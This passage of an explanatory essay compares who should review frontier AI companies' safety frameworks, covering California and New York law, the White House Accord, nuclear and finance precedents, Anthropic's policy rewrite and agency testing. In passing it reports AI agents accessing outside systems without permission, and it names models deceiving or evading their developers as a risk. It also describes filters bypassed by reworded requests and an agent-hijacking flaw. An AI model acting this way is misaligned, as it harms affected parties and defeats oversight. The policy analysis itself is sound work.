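# Who should review frontier AI safety plans: companies, government agencies, independent auditors or licensed verifiers

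## What a frontier safety plan is and what reviewing it involves

A frontier safety plan is a document in which an AI company explains how it intends to keep its most capable models from causing a catastrophe. The companies that write these plans, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest level of capability. Each company has its own title for the document, such as "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy", but the general name is safety framework. The developer lists the severe risks it tracks, the evidence that would show a model poses one of them, and what the company will do if it finds that evidence.

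Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and AI companies. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since made them mandatory for large developers. Both laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

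### From a named risk to a decision to release

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would contain. The company identifies risks, including risks nobody has listed yet, analyses them and sets how much risk it will accept. It commits in advance to safeguards and settles who makes decisions and who checks them. An if-then rule links the analysis to the safeguards. If a measurement of the model's dangerous ability reaches a set level, a measurement of the safeguards must also reach a set level. If it can't, the company should pause development or deployment until it can.

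For example, a fictional developer called Oxbow might have a plan that names one risk, which is that a model could help someone with no laboratory training make a biological weapon. To test a new model for that risk, Oxbow gives the same written planning exercise to two groups of novices, one using the model and the other using a search engine. The model crosses the threshold if the group using it gets at least twice as many steps right as the other group. If it does, Oxbow can release it only if its safeguard, a filter, blocks at least 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in a fixed test set and a named executive signs the release. Otherwise, Oxbow can release the model without the filter.

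Oxbow's plan has no risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept, so a reader can't tell why the mark is 99 percent and not 90 or 99.99. Real plans have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

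Those numbers measure only whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether anyone keeps it. The criteria also come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a field.

### Four jobs under one word

Reviewing a frontier safety plan covers at least four jobs, and different people could do each one. People who agree that somebody should review these plans may therefore have quite different work in mind.

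Before anyone reads Oxbow's plan, somebody has to write the standard that every plan must meet. A loose standard might require only that a developer list its thresholds, while a strict one might set the level of risk that the thresholds have to guarantee.

In an adequacy review, somebody judges whether a plan meets the standard, meaning that it would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it. Compliance review is narrower and checks whether the company does what its own plan commits it to do. Somebody then has to decide whether to act on the result by delaying a release, ordering a rewrite or imposing a fine.

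Suppose Oxbow's next model crosses the threshold. The company tests its filter, which blocks exactly 99 requests in 100, the executive signs, and the company releases the model. A compliance reviewer would have no objection, because Oxbow did everything it had committed to. An adequacy reviewer could fail the plan on the same records, because a blocked user can reword the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent (a filter might catch every version of one request and miss every version of another), but a plan that omits repeated attempts leaves the obvious attack unaddressed.

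Suppose Oxbow fixes this. The new plan suspends an account after three blocked requests and gives outside specialists a month to attack the filter before any release. The adequacy reviewer is satisfied. Then a competitor announces a launch date, and Oxbow cuts the month to four days. The plan is still good, but the company has failed compliance review. If the reviewer reports this and nobody has the power or the will to hold the release, Oxbow releases the model anyway, and three of the four jobs have made no difference to the public's safety.

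The jobs also depend on one another. Compliance review needs a plan precise enough to violate. If Oxbow had written only that it "may consider" delaying a release, nothing it did would count as a breach. Stelling and colleagues found that phrase and "as appropriate" in most of the frameworks they read, applied to actions as serious as pausing development. Adequacy review needs a standard. A reviewer who has to decide whether risk is "acceptably low" without a written threshold will have to choose one, and so takes over the job of writing the standard. This is a large part of why the choice of reviewer is contentious.

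All four jobs differ from model evaluation, which tests one AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Oxbow's exercise with the novices and the filter test are both model evaluations. They yield facts about a particular model, but they can't establish whether "twice as many steps" is the right threshold or what Oxbow will do once it has the results. A weak model can pass every test even if the company's plan is worthless. Because thresholds exist to catch certain models, a company with a good plan should still expect some models to cross them.

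Public debate often confuses reviewing safety plans with evaluating models. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York launched a state research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will contribute to independent tests of advanced AI systems. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out a possible gap in the programme, which is that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly and so cannot test unreleased models. That limits model evaluation, but even with full access to every model, the centre's tests would not show whether the developers' safety plans were any good.

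### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a bill rewriting it in the spring of 2026. The rewrite aligned New York's law with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its section on frameworks last changed on April 3, 2026, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still showed that version on October 24.

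For large developers, which both laws define by revenue, the main duties run almost in parallel:

| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Publish it, comply with it, review it at least yearly | Same |
| Material change to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Same |
| Report with each new or substantially modified model | Summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Same |
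| Risk from the company's internal use of its models | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovering it | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
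| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |

In both California and New York, the framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, the use of third parties to assess risk, the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which should give a compliance reviewer more to check.

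Developers in both states may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Neither statute, however, makes anyone responsible for judging whether a published framework is good enough. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports but has no duty to review their frameworks. The New York bill, in the text the State Senate published, gives the same duty to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, again for incident reports only. Oxbow's first plan, with its easily beaten filter, could meet the publication duty in both states once the company had filled in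 the remaining topics. Both laws penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for having inadequate ones. A developer with a vague plan therefore has less to fear than one with a precise plan.

New York may go further in practice than its statute requires. The office, known as DIGIT, can consider a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks. *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the Binghamton centre will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. If that happens, New York will have reviewers but no statutory standard of adequacy for them to apply. The statute's list of violations also does not include having a detailed framework that is too weak. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time and adds outside audits, but only of compliance.

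California's SB 53 draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information under clear standards, because they hold much of the expertise, and there would be robust ways to verify their safety claims independently. The statute is much more specific about publication than about verification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, presents SB 53 as a first step that should generate evidence for later policy, and argues that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. That is a fair defence of the law as a beginning, but it also concedes that much of the system for verifying companies' claims still has to be built.

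### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing accessed external computer systems without permission. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that risks once hypothetical have become "serious, documented concerns", and expect these incidents to grow more frequent and more consequential as capabilities improve. Such an incident raises both review questions, because the company may have broken its plan or followed a plan that did not provide for the case. An outsider who has only the published framework will often be unable to tell which happened. The reporting duties might not help, because the legal definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death, injury or catastrophic harm, with a separate branch for models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that enters another organisation's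 database and injures nobody could fall outside that definition.

There are four main positions on who should review the plans. Some people would leave it mainly to the companies, which know their models best and already write the plans. Others would give the job to a government agency, which answers to the public and whose findings can be legally binding. A third group wants each company to hire an independent auditor to examine it against stated criteria and report a conclusion. A fourth wants private verifiers licensed by the state to do the reviewing, so that the government oversees them without having to examine every developer itself.

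## The case for review led by the companies themselves

The case for leaving review mainly to the companies starts from how little anyone knows about measuring the risk from frontier AI. The people who know the most about it work for the developers, and on this view the developers should be free to try out safety plans and correct them quickly. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) supports this argument by comparing AI with older industries. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents, all of which involve damage to the reactor core. Drug regulators ask for studies of a medicine's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. To assess the risk of AI helping someone make a biological weapon in the same way, an assessor would have to know which steps a model could speed up, for which kinds of attacker, and whether any safeguard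 would survive the theft of the model. In 2024, assessors had no incidents to count and no proven safety programmes to copy.

Karnofsky thought that mature risk management could take decades, and he didn't want to halt AI development or leave it unregulated until then. He proposed that companies publish rough plans early and keep revising them, as software firms do with the first version of a product. He suggested that critics who find such plans lacking in rigour ask how often a company revises its plan, and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he is not disinterested, but his argument should be judged on its merits.

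The case for company-led review rests mainly on companies' ability to move faster than anyone else. Suppose a statute had fixed the filter standard of Oxbow, the fictional developer, at 99 blocked requests in 100. Once Oxbow's engineers noticed that a persistent user could get through, they could tighten their own plan within days. The legal standard would stay in place even though everyone knew it was too weak, and a careless competitor could go on meeting it. The National Law Review similarly argues that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. This argument concerns how plans improve and doesn't settle who should judge them.

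The comparison with software has a weakness, however. A software firm learns from users who complain when the first version breaks, but the faults in a plan to prevent catastrophes may not draw complaints until a catastrophe happens. Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible harm would remove the feedback that let other industries improve gradually. Releasing a plan early and revising it can therefore work only if somebody looks for its faults in advance. Defenders of company-led review answer that large companies already know how to have one part of the organisation check another.

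### How a company can check itself

Company-led review usually combines the managers' own controls, an internal audit team, a board committee and an outside assessor. The internal audit team examines whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board, so its findings don't have to pass through the managers it examines. Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an AI developer could build such a team.

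At Oxbow, the managers' controls are the exercise with novices, the filter test, the month in which outside specialists attack the filter, and the executive's signature. The head of internal audit then proposes what to examine over the coming year, and the board approves the list. Gomez and colleagues sort these examinations into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether Oxbow's filter blocks what the company claims it does. At the system level, they would check whether accounts are suspended after three blocked requests and whether anybody responds to the alerts. At the governance level, they would ask who cut the month of attacks to four days and whether that person had the authority to do it.

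Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance-level audits are cheap and stay valid for longer, but a company can have excellent procedures on paper while its technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them.

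A company can audit itself with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can examine sensitive material without taking it off the company's secure network. But outsiders may doubt their impartiality, and auditors recruited from the safety team could end up checking controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it understands the technology less well and may also be selling the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. Their example is METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence, which protected Anthropic's secrets but meant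 that METR had to trust much of what the company told it.

Timing is harder to solve. High-risk areas are normally audited once a year, but major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, according to Gomez and colleagues. An audit team can do a narrower, rapid review in six to eight weeks, but that is still up to half the time between releases. Automated checks can run continuously, but someone then has to audit those checks.

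The board committee matters because an audit finding does little good if it goes back to the executive who made the decision. If Oxbow's auditors discover the four-day test, they can report it to directors who don't run the company and who can hold the release. The outside assessor gives those directors a second opinion, and an evaluator embedded in the company could give them one continuously. Still, the directors owe their positions to Oxbow's owners, who would lose money if a launch were late, and the committee has no seat for people outside the company, who would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

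### The White House Accord

The largest American developers have now promised to build roughly this machinery. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the National Law Review describes it, the Accord has four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that enter technical systems in unintended ways.
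- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that he also described the approach as corporate "self-policing". According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president similarly presented it as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The Accord's text does say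 that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

The Accord lacks most of what would make its external review credible. It doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what qualifications auditors need or how they should test, and it doesn't require the company to publish the report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. The board committee has to ensure that problems get fixed, but the Accord doesn't specify what it must do about a serious one, such as delaying a release. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies will also write the rules.

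Even with a better-drafted audit clause, the internal team and the external auditor would both check whether the controls work as intended, and neither would be responsible for judging whether the company had planned strong enough controls. The Accord is therefore closer to compliance review than to adequacy review, and Oxbow's original filter would pass.

The signatories have since agreed on dates, at a meeting with members of the administration's AI task force on December 3, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the White House's account. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the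 same day to review compliance. That is quick by the standards of regulation. The order is odd, though, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they need the minimum standards that an auditor would presumably check. The deadlines also only cover setting up the review, so they can't show whether an auditor will find anything or whether a board will act on it.

### What nuclear operators and stockbrokers did

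The best precedent for an industry that reviews itself is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission on the accident had told the industry to set its own safety standards and carry out independent evaluations. The companies also had a selfish reason to agree, because another accident at the worst-run plant in the country could turn the public against all of them.

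INPO sends teams to each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators, who watch the work as well as reading the procedures. INPO then rates the plant and shares the rating with the industry's chief executives but not the public, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, adds financial pressure by requiring its members to belong to INPO and considering the ratings when it sets premiums.

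INPO was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can shut them down. That backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had warned the plant's owner about poor management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's leadership to its board, and the top executives soon left. Peer review found the problem early and helped to remove the people responsible, but the plant kept running until the government ordered it to shut.

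Frontier AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' motives, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably lead to harsh rules for all of them. But they lack much of what made INPO work. Electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so they could lend each other engineers without helping a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic's unreleased model would learn things that Anthropic spends heavily to protect. No insurer has the role that the nuclear mutual had, and no federal agency can close a frontier developer's operations as the Commission closed Peach Bottom.

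The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, avoids the problem of rivals by employing its own examiners. It is a private body, funded largely by fees from the American brokerage firms it oversees. Unlike with the Accord, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. In 2009 a committee it set up to examine its failures concluded that its staff had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, despite credible warnings.

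INPO and FINRA are therefore good evidence that an industry can supply expertise and do much of the daily work of review. But in both cases a government agency could step in when the industry's own pressure failed, so they are poor evidence that an industry can do this alone.

### What the published plans show

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks, which partly tests whether AI companies have built risk management processes on their own initiative. One researcher scored the sections on identifying, analysing and treating risk, a second scored governance, and two more checked all the results. Each of the 780 scores came with quotations and a reason. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions and 50 percent for a moderately detailed answer, and it scores lower for tentative wording such as "we may" than for a commitment such as "we will".

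Three of the criteria correspond closely to parts of the Accord. These are the scores for seven of the companies, in percent:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 10 | 10 or less |
| Meta | 0 | 10 | 10 or less |
| xAI | 10 | 10 | 10 or less |
| Microsoft | 50 | 10 | 10 or less |
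| G42 | 25 | 90 | 10 or less |

Seven of the twelve companies, including Nvidia, scored zero on internal audit. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, did best on external audit because it committed to a yearly one, but SaferAI, where the scorers worked, had helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Anthropic's score of 75 is also qualified, because its outside review covered whether the company had followed its procedures and explicitly excluded whether the results were any good. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

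Companies may do more or less than their frameworks promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report of test results, although its framework had committed the company to sharing such results.

Immature science can excuse a vague risk threshold, but it is a much weaker excuse for having no auditor. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, as one would expect if nobody yet knows how to do it. On governance, such a company would score 75 percent, but the median company scored only 20 percent. Board committees and internal auditors are long-established, and companies can appoint them without any breakthrough in AI research. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may score poorly on governance because they have not adopted practices that already exist.

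Revision has not reliably improved the plans either. Google DeepMind and xAI both updated their frameworks during the study, and both frameworks became less specific in places. An earlier Google DeepMind version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI research as an example of the speedup a model would have to cause to cross a threshold. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" historical rates, and it replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and in August it published a final framework that omitted the draft's thresholds.

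Two companies are a small sample, and some of these changes may reflect real learning. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it was learning or backing away from its commitments. These revisions did badly on Karnofsky's proposed test of a good company, which is whether it keeps a list of its open questions and works through them.

### Anthropic's rewrite

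Anthropic is the fairest test of company-led review because it explained why it changed its policy. The company had pledged to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on roadmaps of planned safety work and published reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

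Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Another argument for the change is that rigid commitments can distort risk assessments. A company that must stop work when a model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it, and a more flexible policy might lead to a more honest assessment.

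These are serious reasons, and the old pledge was not absolute. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed similar capabilities without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind and Meta also measure some risks against what other models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended such flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could penalise a company whose competitors are less strict. But as Stelling and colleagues note, one company's lower standard then becomes part of the baseline for the rest.

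So Anthropic explained the rewrite well, but the rewrite weakened the commitment that outsiders could most easily have held the company to. No internal auditor could have prevented this, because auditors check conduct against the policy, and the policy itself had changed. A board committee could have refused the change, but it would have faced the same competitors as the managers. California's law would let any developer make a similar change to its framework, as long as it published a justification.

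Anthropic's reasoning also counts against leaving review to the companies. If a developer can't sustain a strict standard unless its rivals keep it too, better internal checks won't solve the problem, because each company's checks bind only that company. Anthropic acknowledged this in the earlier version of its policy, promising that if it ever lowered its safeguards to match a competitor's, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

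## The case for review by a government agency

A government agency can hold every developer to the same standard, which no developer can do alone. Suppose Oxbow wants to give outside specialists a month to attack its filter, but a rival allows only four days and is winning customers. An agency can require both companies to allow a month, which would remove much of the worry about competitors that led Anthropic to loosen its policy.

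An agency also answers to the public, through ministers, legislators and courts. The people who would suffer most from a catastrophe can vote for those legislators, but they have no seat on Oxbow's board. Public money pays the agency's staff, so they don't risk losing a contract when they report a harsh finding. A legislature can also give an agency the power to demand records. METR had no such power when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, so it had to rely mainly on the company's own answers.

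Governments also know things about weapons and attackers that they can't publish. Oxbow's exercise with novices counts every correct step equally, but real attackers may keep failing at one or two steps, and only scientists with security clearances may know which. Anthropic faced this problem with nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's models and gave the company a list of signs that separate dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which it announced in 2025.

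### Four public bodies and what they review

The public bodies that now examine frontier AI have these advantages only in part:

| Body | What it reviews | Legal basis | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Safety frameworks, a report on each model, and models themselves | EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
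| CAISI (United States) | Models and their safeguards | Voluntary agreements | Dozens in 2025 |
| UK AISI | Models and their safeguards | Voluntary agreements | More than 100 technical staff |
| New York's centre at Binghamton | AI systems, and possibly safety frameworks | A university research centre with no regulatory powers of its own | More than 80 contributing scientists |

The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of the four with legal powers over developers' safety plans. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public safety. Most large developers have chosen to do this by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

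A company that has signed the Code sends the AI Office its framework, without redactions, within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year, it also sends an assessment of whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Before putting a model on the European market, the company must also report its risk analysis, test results, safeguards and reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office can ask for more documents, test the model itself or appoint outside experts to test it. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

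Oxbow would therefore have to explain to the AI Office why a filter that misses 1 request in 100 is good enough, and officials could challenge the answer. They would have no official number to compare the miss rate with, because the Code has each developer set and justify its own limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office can review whether a plan is adequate, but it has to settle part of the standard case by case.

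Its record is still short because its enforcement powers over these companies began only on August 2, 2026. Its staff figure also includes people who work on research funding, innovation and other parts of the Act. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside technical help with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, which suggests it didn't expect its own employees to do all the work.

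CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both mainly evaluate models. Neither has a legal duty to judge a developer's framework, and developers can refuse them access. Companies have still given them more access than the public gets. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also gave non-public details of its safeguards against biological misuse to UK AISI, which sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

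The company's account of this collaboration is good evidence that government testers can find faults the developer missed. But the company had agreed to take part, so its account doesn't show how a reluctant developer would behave. Nor does fixing a flaw in one product show whether the company's plan would have caught the next flaw.

New York's centre is the hardest to classify because it is partly public and partly private. The state runs it through Binghamton University, but its interim directors come from two private universities, Cornell and Columbia. It had a $30 million gift from private donors and $25 million from the state when SUNY (2026), the state university system, announced it in January. The centre will use computers from Empire AI, a partnership with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer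 centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). The centre's researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

The centre's part in reviewing safety plans is less certain. The Paypers describes the centre as reviewing frameworks with the state office DIGIT, but a Politico report, which Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) reproduces, says only that the governor's office hopes the researchers will scrutinise them. The restriction to public information that Engadget pointed out matters less for adequacy review than for testing unreleased models. The frameworks will be public from January 2027, apart from redactions, and a scientist at Binghamton could explain, without seeing anything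 secret, why Oxbow's filter is too weak. But the scientist would need the company's records to find out that Oxbow had cut its month of attacks to four days.

### Two designs for an American reviewer

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give the federal government both adequacy review and compliance review. It would cover only a handful of companies, those that have started or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

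A regulator would write minimum standards for five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- the automation of AI research;
- large-scale manipulation, particularly by foreign states;
- models that act autonomously and escape human control.

For each risk, a framework would have to explain how the company tests for it, why those tests are sufficient, which results would make the company respond and when it would tell the government. Companies would contribute evidence to the standards but wouldn't write them. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle and could raise the minimum after one company showed that a stronger safeguard worked. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but no update could reduce the public's margin of safety.

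Under these rules the regulator could require every filter to withstand repeated attempts by the same user. One federal team would then test Oxbow's models, and another would continuously examine the company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI gives a good reason for having both. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, but the government may have to examine the company to discover that it never ran its tests.

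ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers do much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge whether a framework is adequate, because those judgments also shape the next set of standards. For example, checking that a filter can withstand a hundred attempts to bypass it is a technical job, but setting the number at a hundred rather than a thousand means deciding how much risk the public should bear. There is a strong case for leaving that decision to officials whom voters can hold responsible.

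The promise never to reduce the margin of safety will be hard to keep, though. A regulator would have to compare margins from one cycle to the next, and the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave developers on risk tolerance suggest that nobody yet measures such margins well. The blueprint also recommends dedicated funding and hiring powers but does not estimate how much money or how many people the government would need.

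OpenAI published the second plan on June 2, 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed each provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their capabilities and safeguards, assess the remaining risk and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but CAISI couldn't block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

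OpenAI wanted to avoid making one government office the gatekeeper for every release, and Khan considers that aim legitimate. Her main criticism is that the evaluation would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. If Oxbow and four competitors submitted models in the same month, some of them might reach the market before anyone had finished testing them. A developer could gain by submitting its model in a busy month. Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension when it runs late, which would remove much of that incentive without letting the agency delay a model indefinitely.

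OpenAI's plan also divides the work differently from ARI's. CAISI would evaluate models, and each company would hire an auditor to check every year whether it was following its framework. No one would clearly be responsible for deciding whether the framework was adequate. Oxbow could pass its yearly audit with a weak framework, and CAISI might discover the weakness only when it tested a finished model.

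Khan questions whether private assessors should have such a large role. Governments usually bring them in when officials have too many assessments to handle, but she counts only about five frontier developers. She argues that government assessors could start sooner, would have no client to please and could work close to classified information. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessors might make sense if the number of models grows. She also warns that officials would need new clearances and data-sharing arrangements before they could use secret intelligence in a model evaluation, so access to classified information is only partly an advantage today.

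### Which audits need the state

A comparison with other industries supports a narrower role for the state. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices, medical software and company accounts. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where auditors needed intrusive checks or sensitive information. They also tended to do more of it in industries with few firms. Private firms do most of the auditing of radio devices because the devices are numerous and comparatively harmless.

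From these cases Stein and colleagues derived a procedure for deciding who should do an audit. Policymakers first ask whether the audit is critical enough to need someone independent of the company. They then ask who has the people, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them, and choose the type of auditor that fits both answers. For advanced AI, this leads to the following division:

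| Audit | Who should do it |
| --- | --- |
| Tests for critical risks that need access to a model's internal workings or to sensitive information | Public bodies, with experts they appoint |
| Audits of how the company manages risk | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Audits of the company's security | Mostly private auditors under public oversight |
| Standard tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs | Private evaluators under public oversight |

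Stein and colleagues count a company's risk thresholds and safeguards as part of how it manages risk, so their proposal would give much of the review of a safety plan to private auditors. ARI would have government judge whether those same thresholds are adequate. Stein and colleagues assign audits according to how sensitive and how standardised they are, and audits of management are well established in other industries, while ARI assigns work according to whether it involves a choice about public policy.

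Both approaches are sensible for compliance review, since an experienced private auditor could establish that Oxbow cut its month of attacks to four days. ARI's argument is stronger for adequacy review. Auditors in other industries have standard ways to check whether a company has a risk threshold and follows it, but there is no standard method yet for deciding whether blocking 99 requests in 100 is enough. Stein and colleagues' own first question implies that a judgement this uncertain should go to someone independent of the company.

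The comparison describes how governments divide up auditing but doesn't measure whether the audits worked, a limit the paper acknowledges. A government may take over the audits in a dangerous industry because public auditing is better, or because voters demanded it after an accident.

### Finding the staff

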